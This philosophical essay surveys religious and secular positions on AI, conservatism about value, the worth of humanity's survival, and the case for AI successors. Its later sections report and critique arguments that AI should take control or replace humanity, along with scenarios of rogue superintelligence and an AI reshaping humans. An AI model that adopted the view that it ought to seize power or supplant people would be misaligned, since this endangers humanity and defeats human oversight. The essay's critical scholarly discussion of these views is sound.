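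| Future of Life Institute | Human dignity and self-government | No legal personhood, and no designs that deserve it |

Several of these grounds support the demand that a human answer for what an AI system does. The Vatican and the Southern Baptists think a machine cannot bear guilt. The declaration's signatories don't want companies to blame their software for harm. The Indigenous guidelines make developers accountable to the communities they work with. A law that made a named person responsible for each important decision would partly satisfy all of them without requiring any of them to accept the others' reasons.

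A rule about data is harder to agree on, because the declaration gives each person power over her own data, while the Indigenous guidelines give that power to the community, which may hold songs or medical knowledge in common. Suppose a woman wants to license recordings of her grandmother's songs to an AI company, and the elders say the songs are not hers to sell. She has at least a partial case under the declaration but probably none under the guidelines.

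The documents conflict most directly over whether a machine can be kin. The Vatican warns that people who replace relationships with God and one another with technology end up with "a lifeless image". Another author, who counts stones among her relations, doesn't think being made of metal and silicon rules a machine out. Better evidence about how AI works may not resolve this dispute, because it is about what makes something a relative.

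The views differ less in practice than in philosophy, because kinship does not have to mean equality with humans. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, in keeping with the Māori view of it as an ancestor, but did not give it a vote. A community could likewise have duties towards an AI system while keeping it out of every decision. Those duties might still restrict what owners do. Someone who regards a system as kin may hesitate to delete it when a cheaper one comes out, and each use of the off-switch that the declaration requires would then need some justification.

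Jewish law contains an old version of the problem. In the Talmud, a rabbi creates an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that he cannot speak and returns him to dust. Centuries later, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, called a golem, could count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because the Talmud does not treat Rabbi Zeira's act as murder. Whether a golem can be counted for prayer is easier to settle than whether a made thing has a soul.

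### What happens when AI enters religious life

Official statements may not match what believers want. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied Korean Christians, who already have access to a popular AI service that suggests Bible verses for their worries. Eight people kept prayer diaries for two weeks. From these diaries and interviews, the researchers identified four values in prayer: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then sketched four imaginary AI prayer aids based on those values and showed them to 21 Korean Christians.

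Authenticity, meaning a genuine connection with God, was crucial. Participants often felt that AI's presence alone weakened it, especially when the system guided the prayer too much. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should sometimes leave AI out. The participants' concern resembles the Vatican's worry about substitutes for God, but they were describing their own prayers.

The participants were reacting to storyboards, and people who use a real prayer aid for a month may feel differently. One participant thought typing out a prayer would help reflection, while another found it tedious. The researchers make no claim about how common such reactions are. The popularity of the existing service suggests many Korean Christians are comfortable with some help from AI.

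Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues tested a larger worry, that automation weakens religion itself. In *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (2023), they combined four datasets covering more than three million people. Religion declined more in countries and American metropolitan areas with more exposure to robots and AI, and people exposed to these technologies at work also became less religious. The pattern held when they controlled for wealth and other technologies such as telecommunications. They suggest that people turn to gods for help with problems beyond human power, and that automation makes fewer problems seem beyond it.

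The title claims more than most of the data can show. Robots were not assigned to cities at random, and places that adopt them early may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how quickly young people move away from their parents' churches. Jackson and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result fits their theory, but changing one's answers just after reading about AI is very different from leaving a religion. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT, and chatbots could affect religion quite differently from factory robots because they can give advice about grief or sin.

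*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson et al., 2023) compared human and robot preachers at a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot, then randomly assigned listeners at a Taoist temple to one or the other. Listeners found the robot less credible and showed less religious commitment afterwards. An online experiment suggested that a preacher needs to seem to have a mind. These findings fit the high repugnance scores that Americans gave to automating the clergy, and they suggest that congregations may resist robot preachers without any instruction from their leaders.

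### Whom the documents speak for

Each document has a different claim to represent people. A pope has recognised authority to teach Catholics, but they don't all agree with him, as their widespread use of contraception shows. *Antiqua et Nova* has a lower status than the encyclical. *AI and the Vatican* explains that the note was not meant to correct doctrinal errors, as such notes from the Vatican's doctrinal office often have been. Filipović, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI.

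Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, so a statement by their leaders does not bind them. Sunni Islam has no single authority equivalent to a pope, and Elmahjub writes as a scholar of a tradition whose members reach different rulings. Kim and Strudler, both philosophers, make a Confucian argument, which is not evidence of what people in Seoul or Taipei believe.

The Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite to its meeting, so the declaration's endorsers may not be representative of Americans, even though they look like a cross-section of the country. i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes the meeting as a closed-door gathering of about 90 leaders. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and one of them, the Project Liberty Institute, adds that some provisions on liability and competition need more work. Signatories can also call human control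 "non-negotiable" without giving anything up.

To show public support, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely US voters. In *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a future in which AI serves people, children are protected, privacy is strong and companies answer for harm. Only 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Because the first option combines so many attractive things, the result doesn't show how many people accept each one. More usefully, 72% agreed in a separate question that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning. Trump and Harris voters both favoured the first option by large margins, so the coalition's political breadth does seem to reflect the public.

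The institute is also trying to increase that support. Its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) announces an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. The campaign group Ekō is also collecting signatures. Its page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), presents the text as a stand against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. An evangelical pastor who signed to protect families may not see his cause that way.

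The Indigenous Protocol paper is the most explicit about its limits. It says there is no single Indigenous perspective and warns that reading it is no substitute for a relationship with a particular community. A company that followed all seven of its guidelines would still have to ask the people whose language or land it wanted to use, and they might refuse.

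## Why keep what exists if something better could replace it?

Several of the religious statements would keep machines out of certain roles even if they outperformed people there. Some secular philosophers also defend turning down a better replacement. They hold that a thing's value gives us reason to keep it, even when something somewhat better could take its place. This view, called conservatism about value, has little to do with conservative politics, and its best-known defender, G. A. Cohen, was a Marxist.

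### Valuing a thing and maximising value

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. By contrast, someone who cares only about how much value there is would see a fine old bridge as a container for value, and would replace it with anything that held more.

Cohen thinks people also value things for reasons other than how much value they contain. A woman may value a medieval bridge as the particular valuable thing it is, even if she has never lived near it. If engineers replace it with a more beautiful one, she loses what she cared about. The bridge has particular value, which anyone can appreciate. She may also value her grandmother's chipped teapot because of its connection with her, a personal value that would not make a stranger want it. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we must accept some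 things as given and not treat everything as open to redesign.

Personal value is easy to accept but doesn't prove much. Few people wish they had enjoyed better friendships with entirely different friends. A critic can attribute this to love, which distorts people's judgement in a way that benefits them. Cohen's case depends more on the example of the bridge. If the woman is right to care about a bridge she has no tie to, the reason to keep it doesn't come from her attachment, and other people have that reason too.

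Suppose the boatyard in the coastal village, where families have built wooden boats for generations, is worth 10 on a scale that counts everything good about it. An automated yard, which would have to stand on the same site, would be worth 11, even after allowing for the cost of demolition and the villagers' grief. Someone who maximises value would replace the old yard, because the world would gain 1. On Cohen's view, the villagers may keep it. They can admit that replacing it would add value to the world and still think that a gain of 1 is too little to justify destroying something worth 10.

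Now suppose the automated yard would be worth 100, perhaps because its boats would carry medicine to islands that have none. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* calls Cohen's bias "non-absolute", so the view permits replacement if the gain is large enough, and 100 may well be. Someone who held a sacred value would refuse at any number. But even on Cohen's view the villagers would have something to regret, because they would be losing one thing and gaining another, whereas a maximiser would see only a rise of 90.

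One could decide where between 11 and 100 replacement becomes acceptable by multiplying the value of what already exists by some factor. With a factor of 1.5, the villagers would refuse to replace their yard with anything worth less than 15, and with a factor of 12, they would refuse even something worth 100. Cohen supplied no factor, and he told readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, endorsed Cohen's basic message but partly disagreed with him on this point. Cohen's refusal is a drawback because two people who both accept his argument may disagree about almost every actual replacement.

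However, if a fire threatens two existing yards, worth 10 and 11, and the firefighters can save only one, they should save the better one, because the bias protects both equally. The bias counts against destroying valuable things but gives no reason for or against making new ones. So if the site has room for both yards, Cohen's view gives no reason against building the new one next to the old.

Philosophers also disagree about what would justify such a bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three answers. Roughly, the justification might lie in the fact that a thing exists (existential), in what is involved in valuing it (attitudinal), or in what destruction does to the thing itself (object-affecting). Nebel finds problems with the first two and thinks the third can solve them. The choice matters in practice for things like an undiscovered cave painting.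 Nobody has any attitude to it, yet it would seem a loss if a mining company unknowingly blew up the cave.

### Is it only status quo bias?

People favour what they already have even when they have no good reason to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. Chance decided who got what, so about half the students should have preferred the other gift, but about 90% kept the one they had.

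The results of a survey of Californian electricity customers are harder to explain by fondness for an object such as a mug. The customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was their current service. Among those with reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those with unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

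Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in arguments about enhancing human intelligence. They ask anyone who says that raising intelligence would make the world worse whether lowering it would make the world better. Most opponents will say no, which commits them to believing that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a long scale can be local optima, so humanity is unlikely to be at one by chance. Opponents can still give reasons to think it is, and Bostrom and Ord grant that people can often do so.

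Cohen doesn't need to pass the reversal test, because he concedes that the replacement would be worth more than the old boatyard. The test also requires a quantity that someone could increase or decrease, and the choice between this yard and another isn't a quantity.

The psychology behind the test is a bigger problem for Cohen. He appeals to people's feelings about losing valuable things, and if people can come to prefer a mug within minutes, the same tendency might produce their feelings about medieval bridges. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may just have grown attached to their mugs, which needn't be irrational. But they add that an ethical judgement has to be correct, not just report what someone likes. On their approach, the 11 already includes the villagers' attachment to the yard as one consequence of demolishing it, so counting it again would be a mistake.

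The Double Reversal Test is a second, more probing version of the test. Suppose a poison is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a treatment that permanently raises it, so the level stays the same. Years later the poison wears off but the treatment keeps working, so intelligence starts to rise. If people should not act to prevent that rise, it is hard to see why they should have opposed the same rise at the beginning.

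If a developer had already replaced the old boatyard with the automated one, Cohen's conservative would not usually demolish the new yard, worth 11, to build another worth 10. He would defend whichever yard was standing. This resembles status quo bias, but people treat those they love the same way. A man who adopts a daughter would have loved a different child if the agency had called a week later. He makes no mistake in refusing to exchange his daughter, even if he doesn't believe she is the best child he could have had.

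This reply works for people and things with their own history, but much less well for rules and quantities. The number 40 isn't valuable in itself, so someone who uses Cohen's argument to defend a 40-hour working week against AI that could shorten it has to name something valuable that a shorter week would destroy. Companionship at work might be an example.

### Valuable things with unjust foundations

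A bias towards existing things also seems to favour the people who own most of them. This was a problem for Cohen, who was a Marxist, and he replied that he wanted to conserve only what has value. Injustice has no value, so the age of a slave plantation is no reason to keep slavery. He also accused Conservative politicians of letting big business destroy the traditions they claimed to cherish.

Cohen's reply is harder to apply when something valuable depends on an injustice. Suppose a tradition of temple music survives because only one caste may perform it, and sons learn it from fathers who could enter no other trade. Abolishing the caste rule may end the music. Most people would abolish it anyway, and Cohen could say that justice outweighs the loss. But he doesn't say how much weight his conservatism carries, so the view alone can't guarantee that result. Limiting the bias toward existing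 things to choices between just arrangements would guarantee it. Conservatism would then be less likely to protect injustice, but it would also offer less guidance in a world where few arrangements are just.

Cohen called conservatism an expensive taste because people who refuse to destroy a valuable thing give up the extra value its replacement would have brought. The people with this taste may not be the ones who lose out. If a hospital keeps its traditional ward rounds when an AI system would catch slightly more infections, the staff keep a practice they cherish and a few patients get sicker. The patients might also want to keep the rounds, since most Americans told Quinnipiac they want a human involved in reading their scans, but someone has to ask them.

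### What went into making a thing

Cohen's argument covers anything of value, including ordinary objects such as teapots. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin (1993) argued that people treat a smaller group of things as sacred or inviolable because they care about how those things came to exist. A great painting is a human creation, a species is the product of evolution (or, for believers, of God), and a culture is the work of many generations.

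Dworkin sees each person as a product of both natural and human creation. He uses the Greek distinction between *zoe*, biological life, and *bios*, a life as someone lives it and as a biographer might tell it. Nature produces the organism, and parents, culture and the person's own choices produce her character, ambitions and attachments. He thinks people care about humanity's survival for similar reasons. They see the species as the highest achievement of God or of evolution, and they know that all art and knowledge would disappear with it.

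Something can be sacred in this sense without our wanting more of it. Dworkin observes that people don't treat human life as "incrementally good", meaning they don't think every extra life improves the world. They can think a child's death is terrible and still have no objection to contraception. In his terms, they deplore the frustration of a life and not its mere absence, since no one has yet invested anything in a life that never begins.

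Dworkin supports this with common judgements about early death. If only lost years counted, an infant's death would be worse than a teenager's, but most people think the teenager's is worse. On Dworkin's account, the badness of a death rises from birth until late childhood or adolescence, stays level until at least early middle age, and then falls towards old age. The adolescent has made plans, and other people have given her years of love and teaching. Her death frustrates all of that, while an old man may have completed most of what he set out to do. Dworkin doesn't conclude that murdering the old man is less wicked, because both have an equal right to life.

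What past generations put into a practice gives a reason against replacing it that doesn't depend on comparing amounts of value. Suppose a machine invents a language more expressive than Welsh, and Welsh speakers give up their own for it. The new language may be better by any linguistic test, but it does nothing to redeem what generations of speakers put into Welsh.

One objection is that past effort gives people no reason to keep something now. Economists warn against the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Ten years of work on a bridge that nobody needs, for example, are no reason to finish it. Nor does craftsmanship or a long history always make something worth keeping, since a torturer's rack may be finely made and the smallpox virus has a long evolutionary history. Dworkin says that he aims to describe people's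 convictions about art and nature, not to defend them, and allows that sceptics may be right to call them inconsistent superstitions. Everitt (1994), in *Life's Dominion*, a review of Dworkin's book, reports that the comparison with works of art left him more convinced than ever that the idea was indefensible.

Dworkin can answer part of this, because he never held that people revere everything that took effort or time. They revere paintings but not cars, though cars take great ingenuity. This deals with the rack and the virus, but it also means that investment isn't enough by itself. People must be judging which investments were worth making, and that judgement needs its own defence.

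The sunk-cost objection also proves less than it seems to, because it applies only to effort that people spend as a means to some result. An adolescent's friendships and plans are part of what she loses when she dies, not effort she spent to secure a future. The past can also create duties. A promise binds the person who made it long after the conversation, but it is owed to someone. A living community that has inherited a craft can ask others not to wreck it, and builders who meant their cathedral to stand may have some claim even after their deaths. But evolution never intended anything, so "investment" is only a metaphor when applied to a wild species. Wonder at how a species came about may move people to protect it, but they will need another argument to persuade those who don't feel it.

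### Depending on people who come after us

In *The Afterlife*, the lectures his book *Death and the Afterlife* is based on, Scheffler (2012) also thinks that valuing something is closely connected with wanting to preserve it. He is mainly interested in what would happen to our values if no one came after us. He uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people will go on living after we die.

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would never experience it. Many projects would also lose their appeal. A cancer researcher works towards a cure that may be decades away and would benefit people for centuries, but the asteroid makes both the cure and those benefits unlikely. Engineers, reformers and would-be parents would have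 similar doubts about their plans.

The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which may explain most of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early, but humans have become infertile and no one has given birth for over 25 years. James describes spreading apathy and despair, in which even sex, food and music lose much of their pleasure, and Scheffler finds this plausible. He suggests that we think of a good life as having a place in a continuing human history, so we can't assume that reading a novel would be as rewarding without that history. His more modest "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

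If the conjecture is right, people are less selfish than they appear. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody new is born. Scheffler concludes that, in some ways, the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler doubts that people would dread the end of humanity only because they would grow old with nobody to look after them. He finds it incredible that thoughtfully programmed robot carers would let them contemplate it calmly. He also considers a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity will continue. Their work would feel worthwhile again, but few people would say in advance that the drug could make it worthwhile. He takes this as a sign that we believe the value of what we do depends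 on people actually living after us, though he accepts that this belief could be wrong.

In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston asks whether life is like a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor with the next investor's money, if a generation's activities have value only because a later generation's do. Humanity will end one day. On this view, the last generation's activities would have no value, so neither would those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

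The chain breaks if some things matter without successors, and Scheffler names several. Severe pain would still be worth relieving in an infertile world, and friendship would keep much of its importance. So a cure for cancer is valuable for the pain it prevents, whether or not the patients' own projects depend on a later generation. But every exception weakens the original argument, because the more that would still matter to the last generation, the less our own lives depend on having successors. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both of Scheffler's scenarios might leave much value and meaning intact. Nobody can test this, and Scheffler acknowledges that he is speculating.

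Even if we need future people, it doesn't follow that we owe them anything. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler partly addresses this problem by arguing that concern for the future needn't start from a duty to create as much happiness as possible. He argues that we have an interest in humanity's continuing because our own activities depend on it. We also love humanity, value many things that only future people can sustain, and have a kind of reciprocal relationship with later generations, who depend on us for their existence as we depend on them for the value of our projects. These reasons won't persuade someone who doesn't already have such attachments.

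Scheffler considers in a footnote to his lectures whether nonhuman persons could take the place of our human successors. He thinks they might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts that they would seem as good to us as the survival of humans. He also thinks we want more from the future than shared values. We hope humanity will continue even though later generations will change its values, sometimes in ways we would dislike.

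### The survival of humanity

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the difference seems to be whether other people survive them. Many philosophers think this matters because the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives. But many people believe that adding a happy person to the world doesn't in itself make it better, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. If they are right, the absence of those future lives can't be what makes extinction bad.

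Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores a different answer, that humanity has final value and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. A conservationist can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as the land will hold. Similarly, someone can oppose human extinction without feeling obliged to have a fourth child. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses the term "further-loss views" for views on which extinction involves a loss beyond the harm of dying out.

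Frick also discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection to neutrality. Suppose only Ann exists, with a well-being of 10. If neutrality is right, adding Bob at 2 makes the world neither better nor worse. A world with Ann and Bob both at 8 is better than the one with Bob at 2, because it contains more well-being and shares it equally. So it can't be worse than the world with Ann alone, since then the world with Bob at 2 would be worse too. Yet Ann has fallen from 10 to 8, and the only thing that compensates for her loss is an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out harms in this way. If the objection succeeds, the number of happy lives may matter after all, which could favour replacing humanity with a population that has room for more of them. Any final value humanity has would then have to be weighed against the value of those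 extra lives.

It is also unclear what has to survive. If "humanity" just means living members of the species, it would survive even if everyone died and machines then raised children from frozen embryos. Those children would have no memory of any earlier person, and many people would feel that most of what they cared about had gone. If "humanity" includes culture and memory, the children might not count, and then the species is not what has final value. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what the word means in such arguments, notes that Frick himself raises this question with a case of disconnected generations and leaves it open.

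Others doubt that the reason holds indefinitely. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects any impartial reasons to reverse eventually and favour ending it, so our descendants may have to choose between their partial reasons and the impartial ones. *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. That reason could also run out, if humanity ever finished. Frick can say that a thing with final value need not be worth preserving whatever the consequences, just as Cohen's conservative may give up a boatyard. It might be better to let a species end if all its members suffered terribly.

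### Preservation on whose terms?

All these arguments concern what humans have reason to keep. Some people hope that a powerful AI would likewise preserve humanity, as conservationists protect rare animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world stops developing it.

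They mainly answer that AI will probably have strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to conserve anything. But they argue that even an AI with such a wish would be a poor guardian, because humans conserve selectively. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice, and many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that spread malaria. People might also change the species they protect. For example, some wasps and flies lay eggs inside living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, people might give the larvae an anaesthetic or make the insects use plants instead.

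An AI might take the same attitude to us, keeping humans but editing out whatever it found abhorrent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this might be loneliness, or music. Wanting to conserve us would not prevent this, because a conservationist's other values determine which parts of a thing she wants to conserve.

The analogy shows that "the AI will preserve humanity" could be true in a future that almost nobody would want, though it doesn't show how likely an AI would be to edit anyone. It is also a little unfair to conservationists, who sometimes defend unlovely species. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year.

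Cohen's conservatism has the same limitation. A conservative keeps what is valuable, so an AI that adopted his view would keep whatever it judged valuable in people. His idea of accepting some things as given might restrain it, since an AI that took people as given would leave their music alone, but it might also leave their cancers untreated. To know what to accept and what to cure, it would have to care about people's flourishing in particular, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that such care "doesn't come free".

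## Would it be enough if AI successors carried on what matters?

Scheffler doubted that nonhuman successors would console us much for the end of humanity. But some philosophers and AI researchers think that minds we build could carry on whatever makes human life worth having. Successionists would let such minds take our place.

People who sound like successionists may be making quite different claims. The weakest is that if humanity were doomed anyway, leaving artificial successors would be better than leaving nothing. A stronger claim is that a world of suitable successors would be as good as a human one. The most radical is that we ought to make way for them. Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third, just as a father can hope that a friend would raise his daughter if he died, and even believe the friend would do it as well as he would, without thinking he should hand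 her over now.

### The argument for making way

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, defends the radical claim. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity to be happy, fall in love and write novels.
2. We can build them without human vices and frailties such as cruelty and ageing, so their lives would be much better than ours.
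3. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial lives.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if our choice changes who will exist.
5. So once we can build such minds, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller doesn't want anyone to die early or to give up having children against their will. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says that making way for them would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

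The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Shiller derives from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when the loss to future generations is far greater. Suppose a country burns all its coal, and two centuries later its people live in heat and poverty. Under a different energy policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so these particular people would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, burning the coal didn't make them worse off. Yet most people think it was wrong. Shiller infers that it was wrong because the country chose a future with less well-being over one with more, whoever lives in it. Choosing humans over happier machines then looks wrong for the same reason.

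But someone can condemn the coal-burning without going that far. She may think that people alive in two centuries will have a claim on us not to leave them a ruined country. People living in the heat could make that complaint, but if we never build the happier machines, they won't exist to complain. Shiller replies that almost every policy harms some future people and benefits others, so if only the harms counted, almost nothing would be permissible. He is right that benefits to future people must count for something, but that doesn't show that they count enough to justify ending the species.

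Shiller also responds to people who think human imperfections make our lives deeper. He says that if struggle and the risk of failure are good for us, we can build them into our successors, including gambling problems and neurotic love lives. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current human lifespan and amount of misery were exactly optimal, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that designing a mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolved, and that even perfected humans would still need land to grow food.

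He concedes more to people who value humanity for the diversity it adds to the world, allowing that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. If that fits the spirit of his proposal, part of the dispute is about how much of the Earth humans should keep, rather than whether any humans should remain.

Shiller's principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little by making way for successors. If Scheffler is right that many of our projects depend on later generations, we could lose a great deal. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, draws a more welcoming conclusion from the same idea, arguing that beings we construct, with a mix of human and non-human qualities, could continue the "collective afterlife" and so make our lives more meaningful. This might comfort a mathematician, whose successors could finish her proofs, but it would comfort a cancer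 researcher less if her successors could not get cancer.

### Worthy successors and inevitable ones

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than anyone to popularize the idea, through a podcast and invitation-only symposiums. He says we should build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" it to control the government and determine the future of life (quoted in Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

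Unlike Shiller's thesis, which is about who exists, the definition of a worthy successor is about who rules, so an AI that governed billions of contented humans could meet it without replacing anybody. We would want a worthy successor almost by definition, because an AI counts as worthy only if we would gladly prefer it. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone could build one or how we would recognise it.

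Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports Faggella's argument, made at a New York symposium, that nothing else in the universe may be as rare or as precious as minds' ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compared this ability to a flame and humanity to a torch. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame if it can carry it much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine.

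Someone can agree that AI successors would carry on what matters and still deny that this would be enough. The argument works only if people matter solely as carriers of value, so that a better carrier would make them dispensable. Cohen's conservative rejects this because he values particular things themselves, as well as the value they hold.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), argues more from what he thinks will happen than from what would be best. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. His reasoning was that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and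 power.

The last step of Sutton's argument is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. The first could also change, because countries that disagree about most things have still managed to limit some weapons. His conclusion is also broader than it may sound, since he expects power to pass to AI or to humans augmented by technology, and the second outcome might not replace humanity at all.

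Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Sutton grants that the outcome could be bad, but he encourages people to think positively. He believes humanity's record is poor and doesn't want us to feel entitled to the future just because we were here first. It seems to him that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror.

Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He wants to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole future. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his four-step argument, because if nobody can stop succession, it will also happen to people who don't want it.

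### Successors as an insurance policy

Successors are much easier to defend as a last resort. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defended them this way in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, they regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose artificial successors as a kind of insurance policy, so that something of value could continue if runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic were about to wipe us out.

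The commentator worries that this accepts extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. The policy may also fail against one of the main risks, because a rogue superintelligence that destroyed humanity might well take the successors' computers for its own use. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors could already be in place and might hold the rogue system back. But the commentator points out that if we had AI friendly and powerful enough to do that, we could expect it to save humanity as well.

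Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system might be a tolerable successor. This seems unlikely in the scenarios that worry safety researchers, where a powerful tool pursues a badly chosen goal and nobody designed it to have a life worth living. The commentary repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI gives everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

None of this is an argument against having a fallback. People who try hard to avoid house fires still buy insurance, and we can't be certain of preventing every catastrophe. Even Nina Panickssery, a firm opponent of successionism, writes in *Why I am not a successionist* that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. She rejects the idea that we should choose a successor because it would be "better" than we are.

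### Would anyone be there?

Lavazza and Vilaça allow for successors with no subjective experience. On one well-known theory of personal identity, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and desires form a strong enough chain. If a machine can have these states without feeling anything, a person could in theory survive as an unconscious machine. And if some things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for us apart from how they feel, the machine could continue to have them without being aware of them.

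The commentator doubts that this would be worth much, and asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker. We might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel, but no one, including us, would ever consciously read the novel. A world of machines making discoveries that nobody is aware of seems no better.

This objection is a serious problem for the views of some of the people Vox met in New York. A researcher from a major AI company said he could accept human extinction because AI learns from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But few people would call a library a successor, even though it would also preserve human text if it outlasted its readers.

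Other successionists make consciousness a condition. Faggella's podcast episode *Martin Rees*, with the British cosmologist, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious and sketches a reason in a footnote. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can replicate what neurons do, then we should be able to build creatures that act as we do, and he thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that they feel as we do. He accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know, but he warns people who reject his conclusion only for this reason that a better theory of consciousness might remove that doubt.

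Doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious matters even to someone who cares only about maximising value. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a future of successors is worth 3 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. Letting them replace us then has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is above one in three. A successionist may say that their future would be worth a million times ours, so a one-in-a-million chance would make the two options equal. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the calculation. In any case, extinction can't be undone, and a century spent finding better tests for consciousness would be a small delay in a future that could last for millions of years.

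### Leaving out one ingredient

Successors could be conscious and still lack something essential. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. One of his examples is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, and we would regard that future as worthless.

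It may help to think of value as a product rather than a sum, so that a successor missing one essential ingredient would preserve nothing that matters, even if it had all the others. Consciousness seems to be essential in this way, and perhaps novelty is too. Other ingredients clearly aren't, since a successor with no sense of smell or no interest in gossip would still keep much of what matters. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning that we don't know which ingredients are essential, and that a list of what successors must carry on could easily omit one.

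Yudkowsky's view doesn't rule out successors in principle. Torres quotes him as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences "who still care about each other" and have fun. Yudkowsky and Shiller may disagree less about what would make a successor worth having than about how easily we could build one. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to choose their creations' psychological traits, while Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing that they won't.

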